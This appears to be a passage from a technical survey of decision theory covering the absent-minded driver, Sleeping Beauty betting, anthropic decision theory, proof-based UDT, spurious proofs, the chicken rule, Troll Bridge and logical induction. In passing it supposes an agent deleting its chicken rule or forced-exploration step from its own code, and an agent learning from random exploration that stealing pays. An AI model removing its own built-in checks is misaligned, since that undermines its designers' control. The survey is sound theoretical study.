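Part of the trouble is that he changed p but kept the 0.6, which was calculated from the old p. If he instead uses 1/(1 + p), the formula becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), and the best p is about 0.53, which still differs from the plan. A commenter on Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) explained that the formula counts the payoff of a trip that reaches the second exit at both exits, although the driver receives it only once. This makes the numerator exactly twice 4p − 3p².

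Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver controls only what he does at the exit where he is now. Let q be the probability that he continues at the other one. Continuing with probability p here is then worth

(4p + 4q − 6pq)/(1 + q).

His expected payoff changes with p at a rate of (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), so he should continue for certain if q is below 2/3 and exit for certain if it is above 2/3. He knows that he will reason the same way at both exits, so the only consistent answer is p = q = 2/3, which matches his original plan.

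In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) points out a weakness in this solution. If q is 2/3, every choice at the present exit is worth 8/5, so the driver has no particular reason to choose 2/3, and it is unclear how he can be sure that he chooses it at the other exit. The solution also needs a way to randomise. Without one, the best plan is always to continue, for a payoff of 1, but neither continuing nor leaving is a stable choice. If the driver expects to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving now seems to be worth 2. If he expects to leave, he must be at the first exit and should continue.

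In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein question whether the driver controls only his present action. They ask why he should treat a change of mind as a single event that gives him no evidence about how he will behave later in identical circumstances. This resembles the dispute between CDT and EDT over a twin, with the driver's later self as the twin.

Dai's solution does not use the probability of being at either exit. He writes the trip as a short program that calls the agent's procedure S at the first exit and, if the driver gets that far, again at the second, with a fresh random input each time. S calculates that the average payoff is highest if it returns "exit" for a third of the possible inputs. Dai thought this worked, but admitted in the comments that it was not a very satisfying account of what the driver should believe.

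### Bets in Sleeping Beauty

The philosopher Adam Elga's Sleeping Beauty problem separates what an agent should believe from what it should do. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed tails?

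*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011) describes the assumptions behind the two popular answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), each possible world keeps its ordinary probability, and you reason as if you were randomly chosen from some group of observers who exist in that world. If that group consists of Beauty's awakenings, tails has probability 1/2. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers who might exist. Two of the three possible awakenings follow tails, so tails has probability 2/3. People who give these answers are called halfers and thirders, after the probability they give to heads. Repeating the experiment does not show which answer is right, because "tails" would be correct in about half of the experiments but about two-thirds of the awakenings.

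Armstrong turns the problem into a bet. At every awakening, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If the price is £x, always buying gains £2(1 − x) on tails and loses £x on heads, so its expected value in pounds before the toss is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2. If she wants to maximize her total money, she should buy whenever the price is below 67p.

Whether she does so depends on both her beliefs and her decision rule. CDT counts only the coupon she is buying now, while EDT also counts the one she would buy on the other day. The highest prices she would pay are:

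| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| SSA (tails 1/2) | 50p | 67p |
| SIA (tails 2/3) | 67p | 80p |

An agent has to count the second awakening exactly once, either in her beliefs or in the value she assigns to the act. A CDT agent who uses SSA never counts it, so she turns down good bets. An EDT agent who uses SIA counts it twice, so she will pay 75p for coupons that lose her 12.5p on average over the experiment.

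The philosopher R. A. Briggs showed how to exploit an EDT agent that uses SIA. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening, the bookmaker offers another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. On waking, the agent values the later bet at ⅔ × $12 − ⅓ × $19, or about $1.67. It accepts both bets and loses $2 however the coin lands. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes this argument and replies that Beauty would commit on Sunday to refusing the later bet if she could, and that if she cannot, her belief on waking that tails is likely justifies accepting it. This reply is consistent, but it defends updateful choice in general, so anyone who accepts it should also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

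### Which pairings recover the best plan

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised these results in 2022, building on Piccione and Rubinstein. They pair CDT with "generalised thirding", which makes the probability of being at a point proportional to how often the agent expects to be there. They pair EDT with "generalised double halving", which rules out only histories in which the agent never observes what it now observes. If Beauty is told that it is Monday, the version of SSA above lowers the probability of tails to 1/3, since only heads guaranteed that she would be waking on Monday, while double halving keeps it at 1/2, because she wakes on Monday either way. If she is offered a single bet on Monday, using 1/2 also maximises her expected winnings as calculated before the experiment.

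In Tewolde and colleagues' restatement of the main result, every plan that is best in advance is stable for an EDT agent that uses double halving, and every plan that is stable for that agent is also stable for a CDT agent that uses thirding. Neither converse holds. In the example of the red and green buttons, two greens pay best and a mixture pays nothing. If the two rounds look identical, a CDT agent that expects to press red has no reason to switch, while the EDT agent sees that switching would change both presses and chooses green. If the experimenter announces the rounds, even the EDT agent can keep choosing red, as can UDT 1.0, though UDT 1.1 avoids this.

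Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard even when all the agent's decision points look alike, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A plan is stable for CDT with thirding when no small shift in the agent's probabilities brings a first-order gain. An agent can therefore search for a stable plan by making gradual improvements, though that plan may be poor.

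In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) extend the approach to predictors. Suppose Newcomb's predictor tosses a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent, so it is right 75% of the time. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation. For a CDT agent, one-boxing is then better by ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might reason this way even if the predictor does not literally simulate it, because a forecast that always matches the agent's action behaves like a copy.

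Another of their cases shows that a stable policy need not be a good one. Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to cooperate on two awakenings for it to count as cooperation. Dorothea models each awakening as a majority vote among three simulations of herself, which Theodora follows with probability 5/6. A CDT agent with thirding can then settle on cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy available, 0.36, which is the worst, or 0. The method also needs Theodora's behaviour to vary smoothly with Dorothea's. Cooper and colleagues show that if a small change in the agent's policy can cause a sudden jump in someone else's, there are cases where no reasonable theory of self-location makes CDT agree with the best plan.

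The guarantee for EDT also has limits. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) concerns agents that make the same choice despite observing different things. Suppose that on tails Beauty wakes once in a white room and once in a black room, while on heads she wakes only once, in one of the two rooms picked at random. Waking in the white room at some point was certain on tails but had only an even chance on heads, so a double halfer who wakes there now gives tails a probability of 2/3. If she also expects to choose the same way in the black room, she counts both bets under EDT and loses the same $2 as before.

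### Preferences in place of probabilities

Because different combinations of belief and decision rule produce the same behaviour in these bets, Armstrong drops probabilities of self-location altogether. His anthropic decision theory, which he describes as the anthropic version of UDT, uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, the agent's utility function, and "linkings" between agents' decisions. A linking restricts which choices the agents could jointly make, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. Twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma who believe they will choose alike will both cooperate, which confirms the belief. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect, which refutes it. An agent that follows the theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any other agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility.

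The most Beauty should pay for the coupon then depends on whom she cares about. If she wants to maximise the total welfare of her copies, her limit is 67p, as if she accepted SIA. If she cares about their average welfare, two copies gaining 1 − x each in the tails world count the same as one copy gaining 1 − x. Her policy is then worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, and her limit is 50p, as if she accepted SSA. If the average also includes n bystanders, the limit becomes 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is about 57p with one bystander and approaches 67p as n grows. Armstrong compares this to a well-known difficulty with SSA, whose probabilities change with the group of observers one chooses to count.

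Dai attributes to UDT the position that rival theories of self-location are really different preferences about copies. On this view, no bet has settled the dispute between halfers and thirders because each bet assumes some way of adding up the copies' winnings. Dai himself doubts whether the position is right, and asks where the preferences would come from. Few people have a settled view on whether to total or average the welfare of their duplicates. Armstrong notes that human intuitions about identity evolved in a world without duplication, which is a reason to distrust them here but doesn't provide a replacement.

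*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes a related complaint from the opposite side, that how likely you think a coin is to have landed tails should not depend on how altruistic you are. A supporter of UDT can reply that the price of a coupon expresses a policy and not a belief, which seems right about the coupon. But Beauty might want to know how the coin landed even if she has no bet to make, and UDT gives her no way to decide how much waking up should change her mind. The bets show that an agent can choose well without probabilities of self-location, but not that such probabilities are only preferences.

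### Caring about oneself in particular

Dai's other doubt concerns indexical values, which are preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now". People seem to have such preferences, but UDT's utility function ranks complete histories of the world, so it cannot express a wish that this copy, rather than an identical one, should get the money.

Selfishness is also hard to define for an agent with copies, because two recognisable forms of it can lead to different bets. Armstrong considers a machine that tosses a coin. On heads it creates one of two identical people, chosen at random, and on tails it creates both. If one of them cares only about her own body, she neither gains nor loses when the coin lands heads and the machine creates the other woman. A policy of buying at price x is then worth −¼x + ½(1 − x) to her, so she will pay at most 67p. If she instead identifies with whichever woman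 exists on heads, but still cares only about herself on tails, the policy is worth −½x + ½(1 − x), and she will pay at most 50p.

Copying also changes indexical values. Suppose a selfish agent is about to be copied, and one copy will be able to give up a chocolate so that the other gets three. Beforehand, the agent does not know which copy it will be, so it wants the chocolate to be given up. Afterwards, the copy with the chocolate wants to keep it. An agent that could edit its own values would therefore remove this kind of selfishness before being copied. This is what Dai means by saying that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. Armstrong agrees that selfishness is unstable in agents that can change how they define it.

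Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who developed the theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, replied to Dai that this counts against the selfishness. She compared it to impatience that makes a person's present and future selves disagree, and argued that rational agents should resolve such conflicts by negotiating among their selves. She thinks it is always sensible to commit to caring about your copies. Dai was not convinced that her approach would solve the problems on his list, most of which he still considered wide open.

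Kosoy's argument is strongest for an agent that existed before the copying and could have made the commitment. The two women in Armstrong's machine have no earlier self, so Armstrong assumes that agents facing the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike however their situation arose. The women should then act as if a common ancestor had instructed them. A woman who cares only about herself can reject that assumption because nobody ever made the agreement she is being asked to keep. Someone might refuse to pay Omega after the toss for the same reason.

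## Working out consequences by searching for proofs

Applying UDT or FDT requires working out what would follow if the agent's program returned a particular output, but neither theory includes a complete method for doing this. One approach uses ordinary mathematical proof. If the agent and its world are both computer programs, "if the agent returns a, the utility is u" is a statement about those programs, and the agent can search for a proof of it.

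### An agent that acts on theorems

Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, describes an exact procedure of this kind, based on an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov. The agent is a program A inside a world program U, which returns a utility. A has the source code of both. It reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs, and even its own proofs, because numbers can encode both. A also has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether PA proves a given statement. Leaving out one step that comes later, A does the following:

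1. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then U() = u".
2. Return the action with the highest u.

In Newcomb's problem, U calls A once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to decide which boxes the agent takes. If A returns "one box", the opaque box is full and U returns 1,000,000. If A returns "two boxes", the opaque box is empty and U returns 1,000. Both conditionals follow from U's code, without examining A's code. Based on these two theorems, A takes one box.

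A can work without a graph and without being told where its copies are. If someone scrambled the code of U, A would still succeed as long as PA could prove the scrambled program equivalent to the original. Soares and Fallenstein see this as an advantage over graphs. For example, A can handle a copy of itself written in another programming language if there is a proof that the copy's output always matches its own.

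A is limited to what PA can prove. If the world involves chance, or an opponent with different code and different payoffs, there may be no theorem about what an action earns. Slepnev gave no workable instruction for such cases.

### Five dollars or ten

The method can fail even when every theorem it needs is available. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if PA proves that A will not take some action, it also proves every conditional that begins "if A takes this action", including "if A takes this action, it earns nothing". Such a proof is called spurious. According to Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that these proofs are a problem for UDT.

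Demski and Garrabrant explain the failure with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and U returns the value of the bill it takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none.

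This follows from Löb's theorem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for PA: for any statement P, if PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P", then PA proves P. Writing □P for "P is provable in PA" and ⊢ for "proves", this is

if PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

The condition looks easy to satisfy, since we expect anything PA proves to be true. But the theorem implies that PA can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it proves anyway. If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then "if P is provable, then P" amounts to saying that PA is consistent. Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. (The same theorem lets some programs cooperate after reading each other's code, and makes it hard for an agent to trust its own future reasoning.)

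In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find this proof, or finds another in which x is greater than y, so it returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P is true because its "if" clause is false.
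5. Therefore, if PA proves P, then P is true. Steps 1 to 4 only trace what two known programs would do, so PA can prove this as well.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would earn nothing, and this conditional is true only because the agent takes the $5. A longer search does not help, since the agent finds this proof only if it searches for long enough. It is harder to say how long the search must be. Levine lists a version of this question as an open problem: if PA has a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long, how long is the shortest proof of P?

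Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default. An agent could instead look for any proof about what both actions earn and take the action that earns more, but its choice would depend on which proof it found first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 here because the world is so simple. In a more complicated world, the shortest proof might be spurious, since spurious proofs do not get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict.

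Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) works out when search order matters. Its agent has an oracle, tries the possible utilities for each action in a fixed order, and records the first one that PA proves the action would yield. The paper's theorem implies that, in the five-and-ten problem, the agent takes the $5 if the first value it tries for the $10 bill is below both $5 and the first value it tries for the $5 bill. This happens, for example, if it starts with $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill. Knowing its own search order harms the agent, because the Löbian argument requires a step from "there is a proof" to "the agent will find this proof before any other".

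In Slepnev's 2012 example, a malicious proof searcher gives the agent a spurious proof. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and takes the recommended action, which makes the proof's conclusion true. The proof contains no errors, so checking it does not protect the agent.

### Doing what you can prove you will not do

Nesov's repair makes the agent check, before it considers utilities, whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, the agent takes that action immediately. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If everything PA proves is true, the agent never uses the rule, because doing so would make a theorem false. Therefore there is no action that PA proves the agent will avoid, so the agent finds no spurious proofs.

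Slepnev uses this to complete the argument for one-boxing. Suppose PA proved that one-boxing earns $42. Since PA also proves that one-boxing earns $1,000,000, it would prove that A does not take one box. The new first step would then make A take one box, so PA would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the only payoff it proves for one-boxing is $1,000,000. For the same reason, an agent with the chicken rule takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

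Benson-Tilsen proved that his agents need something like this rule. Suppose the designer knows the available actions and the possible utilities, but not which action yields which utility. The only search order that guarantees the best result starts, for every action, with a value at least as high as any possible utility. If PA proved that the agent would not take an action, the agent would record this value for it. It would then take some action with a spurious value, which cannot happen if PA is sound.

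He still considers the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

The rule also doesn't help an agent evaluate other programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world where High, Medium and Low earn 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program never returns "Medium", so it also proves that if the program returned "Medium", it would earn 3. A proof-based procedure may then identify Medium as the program's best option. Anyone who replies that such a program has no options must say how complex a program has to be to have them, a question Soares and Fallenstein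 raise by asking whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

Another way to keep an agent unsure of its actions is to make it occasionally take each one at random. Demski and Garrabrant note that this lets the agent learn the consequences of its actions if it plays similar games often enough, but that taking an action at random can have different consequences from taking it consistently. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might fail to predict a random theft or excuse it as an anomaly, but would never hire an agent that steals as a matter of policy. The agent could therefore learn from random exploration that stealing benefits it.

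### Searching from the best outcome down

Modal UDT avoids spurious proofs without a separate chicken rule. It starts with a list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a list of actions:

1. For the best outcome, check each action in turn. If PA proves that taking the action leads to this outcome, return the action.
2. If no action passes, do the same for the next-best outcome, and continue down the list.
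3. If no action provably leads to any outcome, return a default action.

The name comes from modal logic, in which □ can stand for provability. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a 2015 tutorial by Fallenstein, explains how to turn a program with an oracle into a formula. The simplest example is a world that returns 10 if the agent takes a certain action and 5 if it does not. Here a stands for "the agent takes the action" and w for "the world returns 10". The agent takes the action exactly when PA proves that doing so leads to 10, so a ↔ □(a → w). In this world w is equivalent to a, so PA trivially proves a → w, and the agent takes the action.

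The search works because the agent acts on the first suitable conditional it finds. This makes the "if" clause true, so if PA is sound, the agent gets the outcome stated in the conditional. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for an action that provably earns $10. If there were a proof that taking the $5 bill earns $10, the agent might act on it and get only $5, so PA would be unsound. There is a proof that taking the $10 bill earns $10, and the agent acts on it before considering any worse outcome.

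A decision problem is provably extensional if PA proves that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. This formalizes the idea of a fair problem. For every such problem that can be written in provability logic, there is a finite set of true axioms that, when added to PA, lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get.

The proof is short if the added axioms list what each action leads to. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best achievable outcome. It cannot find a proof that some action leads to a better outcome, because it would then take that action and get an outcome that is not achievable.

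For these problems, it is also enough to add axioms stating that PA is consistent, that PA with this first axiom is consistent, and so on for some finite number of steps, so the added axioms need not look like the answer. The number of steps needed depends on the problem, and no single version of modal UDT is optimal for all of these problems. Yudkowsky and Soares met the same difficulty in defining fairness. For any agent with two actions, there is a provably extensional problem that punishes only agents that act as it does, so the agent loses on that problem.

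### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents results by Sam Eisenstat about an agent that can either cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Wading has utility 0. Crossing has utility 10 unless PA is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10. Almost everyone believes that PA is consistent, and if it is, crossing is safe.

A proof-based agent that wades unless PA proves a better result for crossing will nevertheless stay off the bridge. Let P be "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA:

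1. Suppose that PA proves P and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent's code makes it cross only if PA proves that crossing earns 10, or at least 0.
3. PA therefore proves two incompatible payoffs for crossing, which means it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also verify the search that led the agent to cross, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
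6. So if PA proves P, then P is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent also proves that wading earns 0, so it wades. The optimality theorem still holds, because an agent that adds the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA can prove that crossing earns 10, so it crosses. But a new troll could check the consistency of this larger set of axioms, and the same argument would lead that agent to wade.

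It is debatable whether the agent has made a mistake. Demski accepts that a proof-based agent will not cross, since it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. He objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode when it should be unsure, and that it seems to reason as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. One commenter restated the argument so that it sounds sensible: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent and the bridge will blow up.

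Demski answers with an analogy to chess. A player considering a surprising move should work out where it leads before deciding that only a bad player would make it. Otherwise, the player might avoid the move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees the agent step onto the bridge may fairly conclude that something is wrong with its logic, but that doesn't mean the agent should assume this when deciding whether to cross.

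A version with probabilities makes the refusal harder to defend. The agent assigns probability zero to anything it can refute. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, and wades if it assigns probability zero to wading. Otherwise, it maximises expected utility, wading if tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing earns −10 but crosses anyway. Crossing cannot have had the higher expected utility, so it must have crossed because of that rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing earns −10.

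An agent that gave probability ε to crossing for a bad reason would value crossing at 10(1 − ε) − 10ε = 10 − 20ε, so it should cross whenever ε is below one half. The agent in the example wades however small ε is, because it is certain that crossing leads to the explosion. It would wade even if the explosion were only a millionth of a unit worse than wading. This looks like a plain error because the agent isn't weighing a risk at all.

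Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, because it would both make the agent cross and cause the explosion. Like EDT, a proof-based agent evaluates an action by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows. The tickle defence does not obviously help, because the agent could not learn from a feeling whether its logic is consistent.

Random exploration does not solve the problem either if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. One learning agent gets its probabilities for mathematical statements from a logical inductor. It may cross successfully for a long time and then stop crossing permanently once it finds the Löbian proof.

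### Proposals for better counterfactuals

The chicken rule prevents the failure in the five-and-ten problem, but all the versions of Troll Bridge exploit some form of the rule. Dropping it would bring back spurious proofs, which Demski considers a much more common problem than Troll Bridge. Replacing it would require an account of logical counterfactuals, which describe what would happen if a fixed computation returned an output it may not actually return.

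A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested treating a conditional as spurious if its shortest proof works by refuting its "if" clause or by proving its conclusion outright. Slepnev replied that altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others could defeat this test. Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents the original, purely mathematical form of Troll Bridge, and its argument does not need an altered system. In this problem, a safe action earns 5, while the other earns 10 if the formal theory is consistent and 0 if it is not.

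In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggested that there may be no single correct way to work out logical counterfactuals, just as there is no single correct prior. Rational agents could then hold different beliefs about what would happen if they acted otherwise, subject to a few coherence conditions. The Troll Bridge argument requires that a proof that crossing has bad consequences guarantees that the agent will not cross. Demski's proposal blocks this step because the proof no longer determines the value the agent assigns to crossing. But an agent that may disregard such proofs could also disregard good ones, so the proposal depends on finding the right coherence conditions.

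*Troll Bridge* also mentions the possibility that the problem is too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically will be vulnerable to it. A theory of counterfactuals that gives an absurd answer here may also give absurd answers in situations too complicated for anyone to check, so the case matters even though trolls that examine an agent's axioms are not a practical worry.

### Losing by knowing too much

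Proof-based agents can also lose because they predict others too well. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a 2015 post by Patrick LaVictoire, formalizes this problem in two ways. Both formalizations use PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. In both, the agent looks for an action that provably earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action it finds.

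In the first version, Omega searches through all PA proofs for a proof of what the agent will do. The agent searches through ZFC proofs up to some large length N. This search is finite, so a PA proof can trace it step by step and show what the agent returns. ZFC can prove that such a PA proof exists, so it proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, and therefore that one-boxing earns $1,000,000. The agent finds this proof and takes one box, and Omega fills the opaque box.

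The second version swaps the two systems. Omega now searches through ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent searches through all PA proofs. Because Omega's search is finite, PA can prove its outcome, and therefore whether the opaque box is full. If it is full, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000, and takes both. If it is empty, the best result the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both boxes, so again it takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case. Omega finds the proof and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

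A commenter observed that two-boxing might be the right choice in the second version, because PA cannot prove that Omega's axioms are consistent, so the agent has no proof that Omega's method is reliable. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that one-boxing would earn nothing but does not also prove that it would earn $1,000,000. A supporter of CDT could defend two-boxing more simply by saying that the agent has in effect looked inside the box.

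Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar reversal in a game that Slepnev devised. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both receive nothing. A human playing against a UDT agent has heard that such agents are excellent predictors, and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9 and writes 1, the best reply. The human earns $9 and the agent $1 because the human can't predict the agent in detail.

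In both examples, the agent treats the result of a calculation as settled and chooses the best response to it, much as an updateful agent does when it sees inside a transparent box. Modal UDT is updateless about what the agent observes, but it still uses every theorem it can prove. To be updateless about calculations as well, an agent would have to choose its policy before working out what Omega will do, assigning probabilities to mathematical facts it could have proved.

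## Deciding while uncertain about mathematics

An agent that settles its policy before finishing its calculations needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty. Suppose you know which program a computer runs but not what it will print. If it prints whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you can find out by thinking, but if it prints the result of a coin toss you did not see, you have to look at the coin.

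The laws of probability do not allow an agent to be uncertain whether the digit is even. They require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is even. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is even", because in logic a conditional is true whenever its second half is true. An agent that obeys the laws must therefore be as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950. The usual argument for the laws is that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can offer such bets to anyone who has not, so an agent safe from every bookmaker would have to know all of mathematics.

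A decision procedure that reasons about programs cannot assume that it knows all the relevant mathematical facts. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an agent choosing between 60 cents and a bet that pays $1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The only guidance from Bayesian decision theory is to calculate the digit. If the agent cannot do so, the sensible choice is surely the 60 cents.

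In the adversarial offer, complete knowledge is impossible as well as impractical. The agent can take 50 cents or a box. The box holds $1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, takes the 50 cents, and is empty otherwise. No deterministic agent can know what both options are worth and always take the better one, because the box holds $1 if the agent takes the 50 cents and is empty if it takes the box.

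### Prices on sentences

Logical induction requires a weaker condition, that no bookmaker with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3. The prices can change each day, while a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything that PA can prove in at most n characters.

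A trader is a program that uses the prices so far to decide how many shares to buy or sell. It must run in polynomial time, meaning roughly that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far gives a value to the trader's holdings. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but can rise without limit. A market that no such trader exploits is a logical inductor.

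Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 on nine shares by then. From that day on, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep this price at 50 cents. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B, and shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can spend 50 cents on a pair worth at least $1.

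Self-reference could leave the market without a stable price. For example, a sentence might state that its own price is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy, but at 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. They use the same fact to compute a logical inductor. Their algorithm merges more and more traders into one, and each day it finds prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing.

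### Learning ahead of proof

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of this work, explains informally why the prices become reasonable. If the prices ignored a pattern in mathematical truths that some fast program could recognise, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore come to reflect every such pattern.

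For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes vastly longer on each successive input, and no single proof covers every input. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but may take centuries to check. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas before anyone had proved them. If no fast program can find a pattern in which sentences are true, the prices approach the frequency of true ones, so a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" will cost about 10 cents for large n. The prices also converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. Levine suggests that an agent could use them to estimate whether another program will cooperate before the agent has found a proof either way.

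These guarantees concern the long run. A trader needs infinitely many mistakes to make an unlimited profit, so a logical inductor may make any finite number of mistakes, and its prices on a given day can be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it does not choose which questions to think about. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

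### Estimates for actions never taken

Oesterheld and colleagues note that the natural way to turn a logical inductor into an agent fails, and they credit Garrabrant with pointing out why. In this approach, the agent uses the inductor's prices to estimate the utility conditional on each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and one trader owns most of the wealth in the market. The trader bets that taking the $5 bill earns $5 and that taking the $10 bill earns nothing. Each bet is conditional, so it lapses if the agent doesn't take that bill. At the resulting prices the agent takes the $5, so the first bet is correct and the second lapses. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. As with a spurious proof, the false estimate survives because the agent acts on it, and the agent can keep taking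 the $5 forever without anyone being able to exploit the market.

The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent takes any action whose probability, according to the prices, falls below some small number ε. The agent then occasionally takes the $10 bill, the trader loses its bets, and in the long run the agent takes the $5 in at most a fraction ε of cases.

An agent that makes many decisions cannot safely try every action, because some are disastrous. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent with a forced exploration step would eventually remove it from its own code. A sensible agent explores when it expects the information to be worth the temporary loss and sees no danger of an irreversible mistake. The agent here cannot reason this way, because it scores each day's decision separately and gives no value to what it might learn for later.

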